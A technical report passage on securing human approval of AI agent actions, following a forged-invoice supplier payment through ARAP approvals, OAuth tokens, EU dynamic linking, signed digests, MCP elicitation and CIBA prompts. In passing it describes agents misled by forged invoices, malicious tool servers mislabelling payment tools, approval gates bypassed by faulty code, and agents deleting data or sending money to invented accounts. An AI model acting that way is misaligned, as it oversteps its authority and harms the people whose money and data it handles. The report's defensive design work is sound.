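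Adding the invoice number to the action would stop the agent from using the approval for a different invoice of the same amount, such as next month's, but not from paying the same invoice twice. To prevent that, the company needs a separate rule that each approval can be used only once, and some component has to record that the approval has been used. The key that prevents duplicate approval prompts doesn't help, because it covers only the request for approval, not the transfer.

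### Why an approval's identifier isn't permission

If the decision point checked only that an approval exists, another agent could find `approval-73` in a log, attach it to its own payment and have the payment go through. ARAP therefore requires the decision point to check that the approval is still valid and applies to this caller, subject, action and resource. The identifier is only used to look up the approval, so knowing it does not authorize anyone to act.

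The decision point can get the approval's details in two ways. In a server lookup, it uses the identifier to fetch the approval record from a database it shares with the approval system. If the manager has revoked the approval, the record shows that. A server lookup works well when one company runs both components, but the decision point can't verify the approval if the database is unavailable.

Alternatively, the approval system can put the details in a signed statement, `approval.state`, which is sent with the approval identifier. The enforcement point must pass the statement on without reading or changing it. The decision point verifies the signature using the approval system's public key, so the two don't need a shared database. The statement must name the decision point it is meant for, so that nobody can present it to another one. If the statement contains its own approval identifier,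 that must match the identifier sent with it.

A signature proves who issued the approval and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show whether the manager later withdrew it. ARAP requires the decision point to check for revocation in either case, so a company that relies on signed statements needs a way to tell the decision point about withdrawn approvals, such as a list it can consult. A short expiry reduces the damage if that list is out of date, but it also gives a delayed program less time to use a legitimate approval.

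The agent doesn't need to hold either the identifier or the signed statement. McGuinness advises against having enforcement points forward them to programs such as an agent's user interface, because each extra copy gives someone another chance to try to use the approval elsewhere. The clerk can follow the request on a separate status page.

### Two answers or three

A decision point could return a third answer, such as "ask", when an action needs human approval. Some systems already return more than two answers. For example, McGuinness's essay describes Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), which checks each agent action before it runs and can allow it, deny it, modify it, require human approval, or defer it until more context is available. An explicit "ask" makes the pause easy to see in the code and the log, and it distinguishes a payment that needs a signature from one that the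 company will never make.

ARAP keeps the decision as a plain true or false and adds the route to approval alongside it. Cerbos does much the same, using an extra output that never changes the decision. In Baran's example, a support agent tries to issue a refund above its 500-dollar limit, and the policy engine returns a denial. The extra output includes the requirement (`manager_approval`), the limit and the workflow to start.

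Baran argues for two answers mainly because they keep the audit record clear. An auditor checking whether policy allowed the payment at 09:00 finds "deny" and the reason beside it. Keeping the workflow outside the policy engine also means the engine doesn't have to store lists of approvers, reminders and half-finished requests, so it can stay simple and fast enough to run beside every service.

Using only two answers, true and false, is also safer with older software. An enforcement point written before approvals existed might contain the line `if (answer.decision)`. JavaScript and Python treat any non-empty string as true, so a new answer of `"ask"` in that field would let the payment through. If the answer is false with an extra object, the same program ignores the object and blocks the payment. The clerk can't request approval, which is inconvenient but doesn't lose any money.

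The extra output can also leak information. Baran warns that a message such as "requires approval from the account owner" reveals to an outsider that the account exists. If the output stated the company's 10,000-dollar limit, a hijacked agent would learn how small to keep its payments. The enforcement point needs only a code and an address for requests, and the approval system can show the rest to people entitled to see it.

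A denial with an `access_request` object is in effect a third outcome, so for most purposes the choice matters less than it seems. The two approaches can also work together. AARM could decide that an action needs human approval, and ARAP could then send the request to the approval system and return the result.

### Approvals that end in a token

The main alternative to a second policy query is for the approval to produce an access token that permits the approved action. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a version for single transactions. Applied to the supplier's payment, it would work like this:

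1. The agent sends the payment to the payment platform, which refuses it and returns a challenge. This is a signed description of the payment, with the amount, the payee and a transaction number.
2. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the client application. The application checks the signature and sends the challenge to an authorization server, the component that issues OAuth tokens.
3. The authorization server decides who has to approve, asks the finance manager, and waits for her answer.
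4. If she agrees, the server issues a short-lived token that describes the approved payment. The server may narrow the terms in the challenge but can't widen them.
5. The agent sends the payment again with the token. The platform checks that the payment matches the token and that the token belongs to this transaction.

The draft's example is a payment of 5,000 pounds to Example Ltd. The challenge is valid for five minutes and the token for two. Unlike the token from a fresh login, this one contains the amount and the payee, so the agent can't use it to pay a different supplier.

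This design suits a payment platform that belongs to another company. A bank probably can't query its customer's policy decision point, but it can verify a token from an authorization server that it trusts. The platform also supplies the description of the payment it will carry out. Rosomakho and colleagues forbid the authorization server to base its decision on an unprotected description from the agent, so an agent misled by a forged invoice can't add a reassuring summary. The agent can still request payment to the wrong account, and the platform will describe that account accurately to an approver who may not notice the mistake.

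The disadvantage is that the authorization server makes its decision when it issues the token. If compliance puts the supplier on hold a minute later, the token checks in the draft would not detect it, and the platform would have to learn about the hold from another source. A hold is unlikely to be placed within two minutes, so the risk for a single payment is small. The risk grows if a company uses the same approach with tokens that last for hours.

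*AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) has the authorization server query the policy decision point before issuing a token. The decision point may narrow what the token allows. If the decision needs a person, the server can use another draft standard to give the client a code and let it collect the result later. Querying once per token takes fewer policy queries than checking every request, but later requests that use the token don't get a fresh decision from this check.

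Gazitt's draft also treats a payment amount as advisory context, which the decision point may ignore. The decision point could follow the draft and still approve issuing a payment token without considering whether the payment is for $48 or $48,000. The draft explicitly leaves amount limits to enforcement points further along, so a company that adopted it would still need to check the amount when the agent tries to pay.

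In an older standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the application also receives a token after the user confirms. It asks the identity provider to contact her separately, often on her phone. The OpenID Foundation compares ARAP to CIBA because both wait for an answer from outside the application. McGuinness objects to using CIBA for this purpose because it establishes only that the user is present and consents. For the supplier's payment, the company also needs to know whether its policy still permits the transfer.

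A company can combine tokens with a second policy decision. ARAP leaves room for later profiles in which the process ends with a token. If an authorization server issues a token after an ARAP approval, the token can't outlast the approval. For the 48,000-dollar payment, the company could use ARAP for its own policy check and a transaction token as proof for an outside bank.

A token doesn't prevent a double payment by itself either. For high-impact actions, Rosomakho and colleagues recommend that the platform accept each token only once. To do that, the platform has to keep a record of the tokens or transaction numbers it has already received.

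## Tying an approval to the action carried out

Software carries out a payment some time after the finance manager approves it, so the company needs to know that the payment carried out is the one the manager approved. Banks in the European Union already have to check this for many online payments, and most of the proposals for agents build on the same idea.

### The European payment rules

Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) applies when a customer uses strong authentication to approve a remote payment. She has to identify herself in at least two ways, using something she knows, something she has or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The process produces an authentication code, which the regulation ties to the payment under the name "dynamic linking":

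- The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to the amount and payee she agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

Article 4 also bars the bank from accepting a code more than once. Under these rules, if the finance manager approved 48,000 dollars and a faulty program then tried to send 480,000, the bank would have to refuse the payment.

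Banks can choose the technology used for the authentication code. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

These rules might not help the company much. Article 17 lets banks skip strong authentication for businesses that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. Article 5 refers only to "the payee", without specifying that the code must cover the account number, which is the detail a forged invoice would change. Dynamic linking also detects only changes made after the approval, so if the forged number was already in the request when the manager approved it, the code matches the forged payment.

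### Comparing digests

The general method relies on a digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data of any length. It works like this:

1. The approval system writes the action in a standard form, so that every program produces exactly the same text for the same action.
2. It computes the digest of that text.
3. The approver's device signs the digest with a private key that nobody else holds.
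4. Just before acting, the service computes the digest of the action it is about to perform. It refuses if this differs from the signed one.

The UT Austin slides list this kind of approval among the controls missing when Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's data, because no human saw the exact database change before it ran.

Suppose someone phones the supplier, learns that the new bank details are false, and corrects the request. The manager then approves a payment to the supplier's real account, which ends in 4415. In standard form, the payment is one line of text:

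```
{"account":"1029384415","action":"pay","amount":"48000.00","currency":"USD","invoice":"INV-2291","supplier":"supplier-311"}
```

The agent then rereads the forged invoice and sends the payment platform a request with the false account number. The digests below are shortened and invented, but real ones would differ just as much.

| Payment | Account | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| The one the manager approved | 1029384415 | `7be1…04d9` |
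| The one about to run | 1029387702 | `c25a…9f36` |

The digests don't match, so the platform blocks the payment. The mismatch doesn't show which field changed or whether the change was serious, so the company should log both payments in full. Someone can then see that the account number changed.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a detailed version of this method for agents. Its standard form fixes details such as field order and spacing, since a single extra space would change the digest. It also excludes text that two programs could read differently. If a request contained two fields called `amount`, the approval screen might show one while the payment platform used the other, so Schrock requires software to reject such requests. Software must also reject numbers that aren't whole, so it makes sense to write the amount as text.

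The signature matters as much as the digest, because a program that could change the stored payment could probably replace the stored digest too, but would need the manager's private key to forge her signature. Schrock recommends keeping that key on a phone or security key rather than in the approval system, which could forge her agreement if it held the key and were compromised.

Her device signs a digest of a statement that contains the action's digest and identifies the approver, the service that may rely on the approval, the expiry time and the exact version of the company's policy. Including the policy version makes the design stricter than ARAP, which applies current policy to an existing approval. Under Schrock's draft, an approval given under one version of the policy can't satisfy another, so a company that edits its policy daily would lose many good approvals.

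Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, recommends a new decision whenever the supplier, destination, total value or payment instructions change materially. A digest changes with any edit to the fields it covers, material or not, so correcting a spelling in a memo field would cancel the approval just as a new account number would. The company should therefore include in the digest the fields that determine where the money goes, how much it is and what it is for, and leave the memo out.

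The comparison also has to happen where the agent can't avoid it. In the strongest of Schrock's three arrangements, the payment platform checks the approval before it pays. In the middle one, a gateway between the agent and the platform protects well against planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes, but anyone who controls the gateway's code can bypass it. In the weakest, the system only keeps signed records for auditors and doesn't stop a bad payment.

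### Expiry and single use

An approval should expire even if its digest still matches, because the manager's reasons for agreeing may no longer hold. In Schrock's example, the approval is valid for 15 minutes from when the system prepares the statement for signing, and Schrock requires both the signature and the payment to fall within that period. If the system prepared the statement as soon as the agent asked, a manager who looked at it the next morning would find it expired, so it would be better to prepare it when she opens the request.

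Neither the expiry time nor the signature prevents a second payment during those 15 minutes. The July version of Schrock's draft claimed that a service could confirm, without network access, that a person had approved an action "exactly once". The August version instead states that preventing reuse requires an online record at the service that carries out the action. The correction was necessary because two payment platforms with separate records could each verify the same signature and send the money.

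The platform can limit each approval to a single use by giving it a unique random number and recording when that number is used. It must check the record and mark the approval as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the request arrive together, the platform could accept both before it marks the approval as used.

A crash can still leave the supplier unpaid if the platform has marked the approval as used but not yet sent the payment. If the platform pays first and crashes before marking the approval, a retry pays twice. A platform that keeps the approval and payment records in one database can save them together. If the money moves through an outside bank, the platform should mark the approval first, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate one. It should then send the bank a unique reference with the payment and check whether the bank received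 it before trying again.

Four-eyes review adds another way to misuse old approvals. Suppose the manager approves Monday's attempt to pay the invoice but her colleague rejects it. On Tuesday, the colleague approves a second attempt but the manager hasn't answered. A poorly designed system might combine the manager's signature from Monday with the colleague's from Tuesday and count two approvals. Schrock prevents this by giving each attempt its own random identifier, which every approver's signature must cover. The party requesting the payment isn't allowed to choose that identifier.

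Refusals need the same treatment as approvals. In Schrock's design, the manager's device also signs a refusal, which permanently ends the attempt. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026), another individual's proposal, would record every decision, including refusals and expired approvals, because a log of completed actions omits actions that never happened.

### One payment or a class of payments

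The manager can approve a single payment with every detail fixed, or a class of payments within stated limits. Approving each payment is safer because she has seen the account, the amount and the invoice, but the repeated prompts add to approval fatigue. Approving a class takes less of her attention, but she agrees to payments she hasn't seen.

The European rules allow several kinds of class approval. A payer can authenticate once for a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee. She can also put a payee on a trusted list, and the bank may then skip strong authentication for later payments to that payee. The article on trusted lists sets no limit on the amount of these payments. Creating or changing the list requires strong authentication, so the company could likewise treat a change to a supplier's bank details as a separate high-risk action.

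One authentication code can also cover a batch of payments. The European Commission's text requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees but doesn't mention the individual amounts. If the manager approved 48,000 dollars for one supplier and 2,000 for another, a program could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees. A digest of the complete list would reveal the swap.

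A small open-source package for agents, documented on pkg.go.dev, also supports class approval. An approver signs the name and scope of an action and can narrow the approval to one target. Each approval works once, can carry an expiry time, and can be limited to the machine the agent runs on. An expiry value of zero means the approval never expires, which the documentation advises against for high-risk actions.

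To see how a bounded class would work, suppose the company has had a payment go wrong and now requires approval for everything above 1,000 dollars. A supplier makes several deliveries a day and invoices each one separately. The manager signs this approval:

```json
{
  "action": "pay",
  "supplier": "supplier-311",
  "account": "1029384415",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_payments": 5,
  "max_total": "10000.00",
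  "valid_from": "2026-10-05T08:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-10-06T08:00:00Z"
}
```

When an approval sets limits for a series of payments, no single payment will have the same digest as the approved text. The digest and signature then prove only that nobody has altered the limits. The platform has to check separately that each payment falls within them, and it has to keep a running count and total of the payments.

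| Time | Proposed payment | Payments so far | Total so far | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 2,400 dollars | 1 | 2,400 | Paid |
| 10:10 | 1,600 dollars | 2 | 4,000 | Paid |
| 11:30 | 6,200 dollars | 2 | 4,000 | Blocked: the total would reach 10,200 |
| 12:15 | 1,300 dollars to the account ending 7702 | 2 | 4,000 | Blocked: wrong account |
| 13:00 | 1,100 dollars | 3 | 5,100 | Paid |
| 14:20 | 1,200 dollars | 4 | 6,300 | Paid |
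| 15:45 | 1,500 dollars | 5 | 7,800 | Paid |
| 16:30 | 1,400 dollars | 5 | 7,800 | Blocked: it would be the sixth payment |

Each blocked payment can go to the manager as a request for exact approval. The 48,000-dollar payment would never fit within these limits.

The earlier cost model gives a rough idea of when five exact approvals are better. Suppose the account is forged, each of the five payments is 2,000 dollars, and the manager catches half of all errors. With class approval she checks the account once, so the expected loss is 5,000 dollars. With exact approval she gets a new chance before every payment and can stop the rest. If those chances were independent, the expected loss would be:

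2,000 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125) ≈ 1,940 dollars

That saves about 3,060 dollars when the account is forged and costs 20 dollars for four extra reviews, so it is worth doing if the chance of a forged account is above about 1 in 150. In the model's invented figures, the chance is 1 in 500 for an ordinary payment, which is too low, and 1 in 50 for a payment after a recent change of bank details, which is well above the threshold. These are the best results that exact approval could achieve, because a manager who misses the forged account once will probably miss it again. If she always does, the extra reviews save nothing.

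The calculation covers only an error that all five payments share. If one invoice charges for goods that never arrived, a manager using class approval can't notice, because she hasn't seen that invoice. The company then depends on the matching process and on the 10,000-dollar limit.

Audit records should show which kind of approval applied. Gervais warns in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* against describing an action as human-approved when it ran under an earlier delegation. For the payment at 14:20, an accurate record would show that the manager approved the limits at 08:00 and that software selected the payment.

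### How developed the agent designs are

The method is well established in payments, but the versions for agents are mostly drafts. They also tie different things together.

Schrock's receipts are the most complete attempt to link one person's signature to one exact action. Schrock describes a receipt as evidence and leaves the authorization decision to another component, so the company would still have to run its policy again. The draft went from version 6 in early July to version 12 in mid-August. Schrock submitted it as an individual, and the Internet's standards body hasn't adopted it. In July, the software for checking receipts existed in three programming languages, all in one repository. An outside group had announced an independent version but hadn't finished it. Mathematical models of the draft covered properties such as single use and the ban on approving one's own request, but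 not yet the link between the digest and the approver's device.

Microsoft's architecture decision record *ADR 0026* (2026) describes a gateway that queries a policy decision point before an agent uses a tool. By default, the gateway sends a digest of the tool's arguments instead of the arguments themselves, which keeps private data out of the policy system. However, a digest doesn't reveal the payment amount, so a rule about payments above 10,000 dollars works only if the company chooses to send the amount as well.

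The decision point can answer `require_approval`, which makes the gateway block the action. The design supplies the digest but not the signed agreement, because it doesn't specify how a person's approval would get back to the gateway. The decision point can also tell the gateway to reuse an answer for identical requests for a set number of seconds. The company should turn this off for payments, because a duplicate payment may look exactly like the original.

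*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) covers a wider range of work in which people edit, approve or reject what agents produce. It records an approval as a signed decision in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. If the manager corrected the agent's amount, the log could hold the exact change, her reason and a digest of the content. This makes it easier to reconstruct the decision years later, but the payment platform would still have to check the final payment against the logged decision.

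Bernstein's *Approval cards v2*, from a small open-source project, computes a digest of everything on the approval card, including the agent's stated reason, the estimated damage and how to undo the action. That could help the company investigate why the manager agreed to a bad payment. The project protects its log with a secret key shared between the log's writer and checker. Schrock objects to this technique because anyone who holds the key can rewrite the history undetected. The log may be good enough for the company's own investigations, but a bank in dispute with the company would have little reason to trust it.

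| Design | What it ties together | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| European payment rules | A code, the amount and the payee | Binding law |
| Schrock | A person's signature, one exact action and one policy version | Individual draft, version 12 |
| Microsoft | A policy query and a digest of the tool's arguments | "Proposed", which Microsoft defines as under review |
| Shahid and colleagues | A signed human decision and the work it concerns | Public draft, version 0.2, with two working implementations |
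| Bernstein | A tool call and the whole approval card | Feature of a small open-source project |

The status labels in Microsoft's row come from its *Architecture Decision Records* index, where "accepted" means the design has been implemented. Shahid and colleagues consider their protocol stable enough for early pilots, but advise anyone who needs firm guarantees to wait for version 1.0.

Experience with working code suggests that ordinary programming mistakes can defeat a sound design. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), an accepted record from an open-source project, describes an agent tool in which one approval screen compared digests and another didn't, so a person could approve a step that the software had never displayed. The tool also continued if it failed to save the approval, which meant a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. The project's fix includes a single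 definition of the digest for every screen.

### What a passkey or face scan proves

The manager may approve the payment with a passkey, a private key that she unlocks with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. This is strong evidence that someone with access to her key took part, but much weaker evidence that she read the account number. The checks that companies describe as proof of a human establish different things.

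| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Touch on a security key | Someone interacted with the device | Who it was |
| PIN or biometric check by the device | The person passed the device's check for its user | Which method they used, and what they meant to approve |
| Match with a stored face or fingerprint | The sample resembles the enrolled person | Whether someone replayed an old sample |
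| Liveness check | The sample came from a living person at that moment | Whether that person agreed to anything |
| Signature over the payment's digest | The key signed this exact payment | What the screen showed, and whether anyone read it |

In an opinion piece, Gervais, who runs a technology company, bases several of these distinctions on WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys. Gervais also cites NIST's rule that a face match needs a separate deliberate act, such as tapping a button, because a phone's camera can capture a face during ordinary use. The tap shows only that the person intends to log in.

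Tsipursky reports that Oracle, the business software company, plans to let customers require a biometric check before an agent performs a sensitive operation. If an employee approved a purchase with a face scan and the agent changed the order quantity and delivery address two minutes later, the scan would still match her face, but she would not have approved the changed order.

A signature over the digest would detect that change. But a standard authenticator doesn't display what it signs. Many security keys have no screen, and a phone's passkey prompt usually shows the name of the website, not the payment. The manager has to rely on the application that showed her the payment. If it displayed the account ending in 4415 but sent her device a digest for the account ending in 7702, the signature would be genuine and the platform would detect no mismatch.

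Schrock calls this the gravest risk in the design and acknowledges that "cryptography cannot prove the rendering was faithful". The draft's defences include the following:

- The approval screen builds its display from the same data that it uses to compute the digest, and never from a separate description.
- The company's policy fixes the display template for high-value actions, so that changing the template invalidates the approval.
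- For the largest payments, the payment platform or another independent party also shows the amount and payee on the manager's own device.
- The screen labels the agent's stated reason as unverified, limits it to 280 characters of plain text, and keeps it apart from the payment details.

The July version also claimed that the signed record would expose any difference between what the manager saw and what the platform did. That claim is too strong, because the record contained the payment she signed but no evidence of what was on her screen. The August version lets a service require this evidence and refuse the approval if the evidence is missing, doesn't match, or comes from a source the service doesn't trust. Even this evidence can't show that the details reached the physical screen or that she understood them.

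*Secure Payment Confirmation*, a draft web standard that Gervais discusses, has the browser, rather than the merchant, show the payment details. The bank then checks that the signed details match the payment it expects. This protects against a merchant that shows the customer one amount and sends the bank another.

Companies can test the technical and human parts separately. Gervais recommends starting with a valid approval and changing the destination, letting the approval expire, using it twice, or presenting it to a different service. The payment platform should refuse every time. Tsipursky's test measures whether employees notice when an agent quietly alters an important term. A stronger passkey won't help if the manager misses a changed account number.

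## Four candidates for running the approval interface

Whether the finance manager notices a forged account number depends on what her approval screen shows. Four parties could run that screen: the agent application, the identity provider, the payment platform and the company's own approval system. Each has supporters with working products or detailed drafts.

In each case, the agent proposes to pay the forged invoice, whose account number ends in 7702 instead of the supplier's usual 4415. The sample screens below don't come from real products.

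### The agent application

The clerk gave the agent its task in the application, so she is already there when a question comes up and remembers what she asked for. The application has her instructions, the invoice and the matching purchase order. It can prompt her within seconds, and she can approve the action, refuse it or correct the agent ("use the March order instead"). Some actions also involve no outside service that could run the approval interface, such as when a coding agent wants to delete files on a programmer's laptop.

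A coding agent's permission prompt works like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call, such as a shell command.
2. The application's ordinary code, not the model, compares the call with its rules.
3. If the rules require a question, the application holds the call and displays it.
4. The user allows it once, allows all similar calls, or refuses.
5. The application runs the call or returns the refusal to the model.

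This can take very little code. Spring AI Community's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval* documents an open-source gate whose model is a single flag, enforced in one place. The gate works alongside a sandbox and determines whether a call runs at all.

For the supplier's payment, the clerk might see this:

```
The accounts-payable agent wants to make a payment

Invoice INV-2291 matches purchase order PO-1187.
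Pay supplier-311    48,000.00 USD    account 1029387702

[Allow]    [Refuse]    [Tell the agent what to change]
```

The purchase order is useful evidence, and the identity provider and the payment platform probably don't have it. But the screen doesn't show that the account is new, because the application doesn't keep the payment history. The prompt has also reached the clerk instead of the finance manager, because the manager isn't using the application. A programmer who approves her own agent's commands is both the user and the approver, which is one reason the design suits coding better than payments.

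A more general objection is that the gate is only as reliable as the application's code. Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, announced in a January changelog entry, *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026), that confirmation "now correctly applies" to a group of external tools. The wording suggests that some of those tools had previously run without the confirmation developers had asked for.

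Agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic started. The agent application contains a client, and each service offers its tools through a server. *Tools* (2026), a page of the current MCP specification, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show what they are about to send, so that private data doesn't leave unnoticed.

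These are only recommendations, and MCP doesn't prescribe any particular interface, so the payment platform can't infer from an MCP call that anybody saw a prompt. The specification does require clients to distrust a server's description of its own tools unless they trust the server. Otherwise, a malicious server could label a payment tool as harmless and avoid the prompt.

### Form mode: the service's question on the application's screen

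MCP also lets a server send the user a question partway through a call, a feature named elicitation in the specification. In form mode, the server writes the question and the application displays it. The payment platform can therefore include what it has on record about the account, which supplies some of the information the application lacks.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) pages define the exchange. For the payment, it would run as follows:

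1. The application calls the platform's payment tool.
2. The server ends that call with a result of type `input_required`, which contains a question and a string called `requestState`.
3. The application shows the question and makes clear which server is asking.
4. The user accepts, declines, or closes the form without choosing.
5. The application sends the original call again, with the answer and the unchanged `requestState`.
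6. The server checks both, then makes the payment or refuses.

The question in step 2 could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Pay 48,000.00 USD to account 1029387702? All earlier payments to this supplier went to 1029384415.",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Pay this invoice" }
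      },
      "required": ["confirm"]
    }
  }
}
```

The server no longer needs to keep a connection open while the user thinks. It sends the string, and any copy of the server can continue when the answer arrives, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. Supabase, a database host, plans to use the feature to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). With this version, Model Context Protocol made it compulsory for servers to ask only while they are processing a call, so every prompt can be traced to something the user or the agent started.

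In form mode, a form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and choices from a list, but no nested structures, so a week's payments with a supplier, amount and account for each would fit badly. A server can also set default values, which the application should fill in before showing the form. If a developer set `confirm` to `true` by default, the clerk would find the approval box already ticked.

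The specification protects the question much better than the answer. `requestState` passes through the application, so the server has to assume an attacker may have changed it. For a payment, the server must protect the string against tampering and should include in it the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the important details. An application that changed 48,000 to 480,000 on the second call would then fail the check. But the returned "accept" carries no signature from a person, so a faulty or hijacked application could fill in the answer itself and the server couldn't tell.

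So form mode works when the service trusts the application to pass on the user's choice. Many services do, since the application already holds a token to act for the user. But the specification forbids servers from using form mode to request passwords, access tokens or payment credentials, because the application can read whatever the user types.

### The identity provider

Supporters of this option point out that the identity provider has already identified the manager and can reach her on a device she has registered. She doesn't need to be using the agent application or even have an account there. The agent may control everything in its own conversation, but it can't press a button on her phone. Since many applications share one identity provider, she would see the same kind of prompt whichever agent made the request.

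Companies that sell identity services make this case most actively. WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads records, which nobody wants to confirm, and then uses the same hour-long token to call a tool named `delete_environment`. The token is valid, but it doesn't show that anyone agreed to the deletion.

The usual mechanism is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which Fernandez, Walter and colleagues designed before agents were common (*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, 2021). Their examples include a bank teller authenticating a customer at the counter and a shopper authorising a payment at a till with her phone. In each case, the request starts on someone else's device and the user answers on her own device. An agent that needs the finance manager's approval is in a similar position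 to the teller.

1. The application sends a request directly to the identity provider, without going through anyone's browser.
2. The provider replies at once with an identifier for the request.
3. The provider contacts the manager on her phone. She authenticates, reads the request and answers.
4. If she agrees, the application receives an access token. It can ask for the result repeatedly (poll), wait for a notice and then collect it (ping), or have the provider deliver it (push).

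The important parts of the request for the supplier's payment might be:

```
scope            = openid payments
login_hint       = finance-manager@example.com
binding_message  = Pay 48000 USD supplier-311 ref Q4K9
requested_expiry = 3600
```

The application chooses the approver, because it has to identify the person to contact with exactly one hint, here an email address. The company therefore needs the identity provider or the policy decision point to check that this person may approve 48,000 dollars. Without that check, a misdirected agent could send the request to someone less careful.

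The optional binding message is the only part of the basic request meant to describe the transaction to the finance manager. Fernandez and colleagues intended it to connect two screens, so that the shopper who sees the same short code on the till and on her phone can tell that the prompt belongs to her purchase. The finance manager isn't looking at the clerk's screen, so she has nothing to compare the code with. She needs the payment details, but the specification advises keeping the message short and in simple plain text.

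The application also writes this message. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* includes a code sample in which a function in the agent's program builds the message from the details of the tool call. If the call contains the forged account number, the message will either show it or leave it out. Auth0, which sells identity services, claims that even a compromised agent can't perform sensitive actions without explicit approval. That is true only if the payment platform refuses every call that lacks the token from this approval, and if the message the manager read was accurate.

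### Adding the details of the action

Rich Authorization Requests offer more room than a binding message. In this standard, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, added a field called `authorization_details` that describes the requested action as structured data. One of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples is a bank transfer, where the field holds the amount, currency and payee that the user needs to see before she consents. CIBA allows additional fields, so a single request can use both standards. The supplier's payment could look like this:

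```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "supplier_payment",
    "amount": "48000.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "creditor": "supplier-311",
    "creditor_account": "1029387702",
    "invoice": "INV-2291"
  }
]
```

The identity provider can turn this into a proper screen on the manager's phone:

```
Accounts-payable application asks for your approval

Pay supplier-311        48,000.00 USD
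Account                 1029387702
Invoice                 INV-2291

[Approve]    [Deny]
```

The manager sees a clear summary of a forged payment. The identity provider has no record of earlier payments, so the manager would notice the forgery only by remembering the old account number. The OAuth draft in which the payment platform signs a description of the transaction would partly help, because the platform could choose to mention that the account is new.

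Each kind of action also needs its own set of fields, and the standard doesn't define a way to publish them, so the application's developers and the identity provider have to agree privately on what `supplier_payment` contains. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft written at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a way for applications to look up the fields and a standard error for requests with missing fields. This matters more for agents than for older software because an agent may connect to a service its developers had never heard of.

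IBM described a commercial version in March 2026, together with Auth0 and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. IBM's agents propose actions, and a policy engine lets routine ones proceed. For a high-risk action, Auth0 sends the responsible person a CIBA request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The person taps a YubiKey to approve.

The three companies call the model an industry first and claim that it gives clear proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. These are claims about their own products, and IBM offers no measurements of how people respond to the prompts. The example message gives the amount and the vendor's name but not the account number, which is the one detail that the forged invoice changed.

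*Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a product manager at Yubico, argues that attackers routinely intercept ordinary phone prompts through social engineering or by taking over a phone number. Taking over a number mainly threatens codes sent by text message, because a prompt inside a registered app isn't sent to the number. Social engineering is the more serious worry, since a caller can pose as the IT department and ask the manager to approve "the test payment". A hardware key stops a remote attacker from answering for her, but she may still believe the caller and tap it herself.

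CIBA also leaves each provider to work out how to reach the user's device. *CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026) proposes a common method for waking a registered device, but so far it is one person's draft. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* profile of CIBA tightens security for financial data and similar high-risk uses, so banks have a firmer starting point than most other companies.

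### The service acted on

The payment platform is the only party that will actually move the money, so it can describe exactly what it is about to do. It also has the account's history, and it receives the request whichever agent or application sent it. If the platform runs the approval interface, an application with a faulty permission prompt can't get around it. The manager could see this:

```
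Payment waiting for confirmation

Supplier     supplier-311
Amount       48,000.00 USD
Account      1029387702   FIRST PAYMENT TO THIS ACCOUNT
             23 earlier payments went to 1029384415

[Confirm]    [Reject]
```

Of the sample screens so far, only this one and the form the platform wrote give her a good reason to stop. The platform can give her one because it compares the request with its own records, so the agent's mistaken view of the invoice doesn't affect the comparison.

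*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a protocol for this kind of confirmation. The name stands for Confirmation with Human in the Loop Exchange of Quotations. In one motivating example, a user discusses flights at length with a travel agent program and finally tells it to "go ahead and book it". The program books business class, which she can't afford. In another, a banking agent invents an account number and sends money to the wrong place.

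CHEQ adds a confirmation server, which shows the action to the user and signs her answer. It may be part of the service itself or belong to a third party. For the supplier's payment, the steps would be:

1. The agent asks the payment platform to pay.
2. The platform recognises that the caller is an agent, finds that its rules require confirmation, and replies that it has accepted the request but not yet carried it out. The reply contains three web addresses: one for the confirmation server, one for this transaction and one for the eventual result.
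3. The agent application keeps the result address and passes the other two to the user's browser.
4. The browser opens the confirmation server, where the user logs in.
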